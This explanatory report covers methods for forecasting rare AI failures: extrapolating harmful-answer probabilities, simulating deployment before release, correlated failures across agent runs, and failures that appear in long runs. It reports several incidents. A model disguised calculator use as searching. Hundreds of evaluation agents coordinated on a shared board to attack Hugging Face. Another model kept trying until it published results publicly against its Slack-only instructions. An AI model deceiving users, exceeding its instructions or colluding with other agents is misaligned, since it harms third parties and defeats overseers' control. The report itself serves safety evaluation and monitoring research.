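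Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability $p$ of at least 0.1%, and the worst query has a probability of 1%. For a line through those two points, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
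| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 26% (forecast) |

Developers may care more about whether the behaviour will occur at all. If the model answers each of the $n$ queries once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when every query has the same probability. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, at least one will get one about 86% of the time.

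To test the method, Jones and colleagues used up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. In most tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

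| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 means the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong. It did better at forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of 10. It also underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because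 they make a model look safer than it is.

The method also worked in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for useful instructions in any wording. Its predictions of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. In another test, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to see whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The forecasts were again better than the baseline's, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

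The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as deployment queries. It corrects for a larger number of queries but not for distribution shift, and people who want harmful answers will change their queries when the first ones fail. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, and the test may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, while deployed models answer billions of queries. For an agent that works for hours, even the first step takes a lot of time and compute, because measuring a small probability means repeating the whole task many times.

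### Forecasts checked after release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of artificial queries, not real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have since compared forecasts with real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an older model and cut each off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a language model grades it for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same language-model graders to the new model's real replies. Their data covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

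OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 series was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the rates vary widely, and it is easy to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one.

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The researchers improved the simulation after the model was already public, then froze their forecasts before looking at the real rates. On average, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

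Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and 9 changed by less. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 but for only 3 of the 9. A developer most needs to foresee large changes, but nobody knows before release which failures will change.

Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

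Very rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can miss failures that build up over many steps. In a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a second language model imitated the agent's tools. Another model then classified sessions as real or simulated, and with the best imitation it did no better than chance. This is evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but it does not show that the simulation predicts how often long sessions go wrong.

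Outsiders have less data for forecasting. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasting exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents than for the rest.

### When runs are not separate draws

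The calculations so far are for independent runs. Suppose an operator has 50 copies of an agent, each with an 8.2% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about four fail on average, and at least one almost certainly does. If they all share one weakness that a single event can trigger, the average is still about four, but there is an 8.2% chance that all 50 fail and otherwise none do. The shared weakness is better for an operator who can't tolerate a single failure, while independent failures are better for one who can tolerate four but not 50.

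Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. The variance of the number of failures is then

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

and $n$ runs give only as much information about the average rate as $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 122 runs are worth about nine, and no number of runs is worth more than ten. Dependence also undermines the gains from pooling copies.

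The runs in the July test were not fully independent. AISI found that the 19 actions fell into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents reused material that an earlier agent had left online. The 98.6% figure is therefore more useful as an example of the calculation than as a description of that test.

Runs depended on each other far more in an incident at OpenAI the same month, in which agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on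 a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All those launched, if there were at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
| Those that used the board | about 58% |
| The 533 active on the board during the main period of the attack | over 90% |

If 1,200 agents had each decided independently with a 58% chance of joining, the number who joined would almost always have been between 650 and 750. That range badly understates the real uncertainty, because without the board the number might have been close to zero. One agent also had unusual influence, since nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

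Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this risk. If one agent in 20,000 would start such a board, a test of 1,000 isolated agents would miss it 95% of the time. Among 20,000 agents running together, at least one would start a board about 63% of the time, and hundreds might then join. Shared mistakes by the people running the tests also make the agents' failures less independent. Many of the agents on the board had accidentally received impossible tasks, as some agents in the British test had received a faulty prompt.

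### Failures that appear in long use

An agent has more opportunities to fail in a long run than in a short one. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of taking some harmful action, a one-hour test will almost never show it. But the action has about a 10% chance of occurring in a 100-hour run, and about a 99% chance of occurring at least once across 50 such runs. Some failures may not appear in short tests at all.

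OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but it also published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up, but this one kept trying for about an hour before it succeeded, so a shorter test would have recorded no failure.

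OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something the user would not approve.
- It gave users a better view of long sessions and more control over them.

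OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. However, the replay tested only known kinds of failure. OpenAI also doesn't say how many sessions or hours the model ran after access was restored, so nobody outside the company can use the lack of serious incidents to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

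Monitoring can still help when the failure rate is unknown, because it lets the operator stop further runs after the first failure. At a failure rate of 1%, an operator should expect about 100 failures if all 10,000 planned runs go ahead, but only one if the runs happen in sequence and stop at the first failure. This works only if someone notices the failure in time and a single failure is tolerable. In the British test, the institute stopped every run within about an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.
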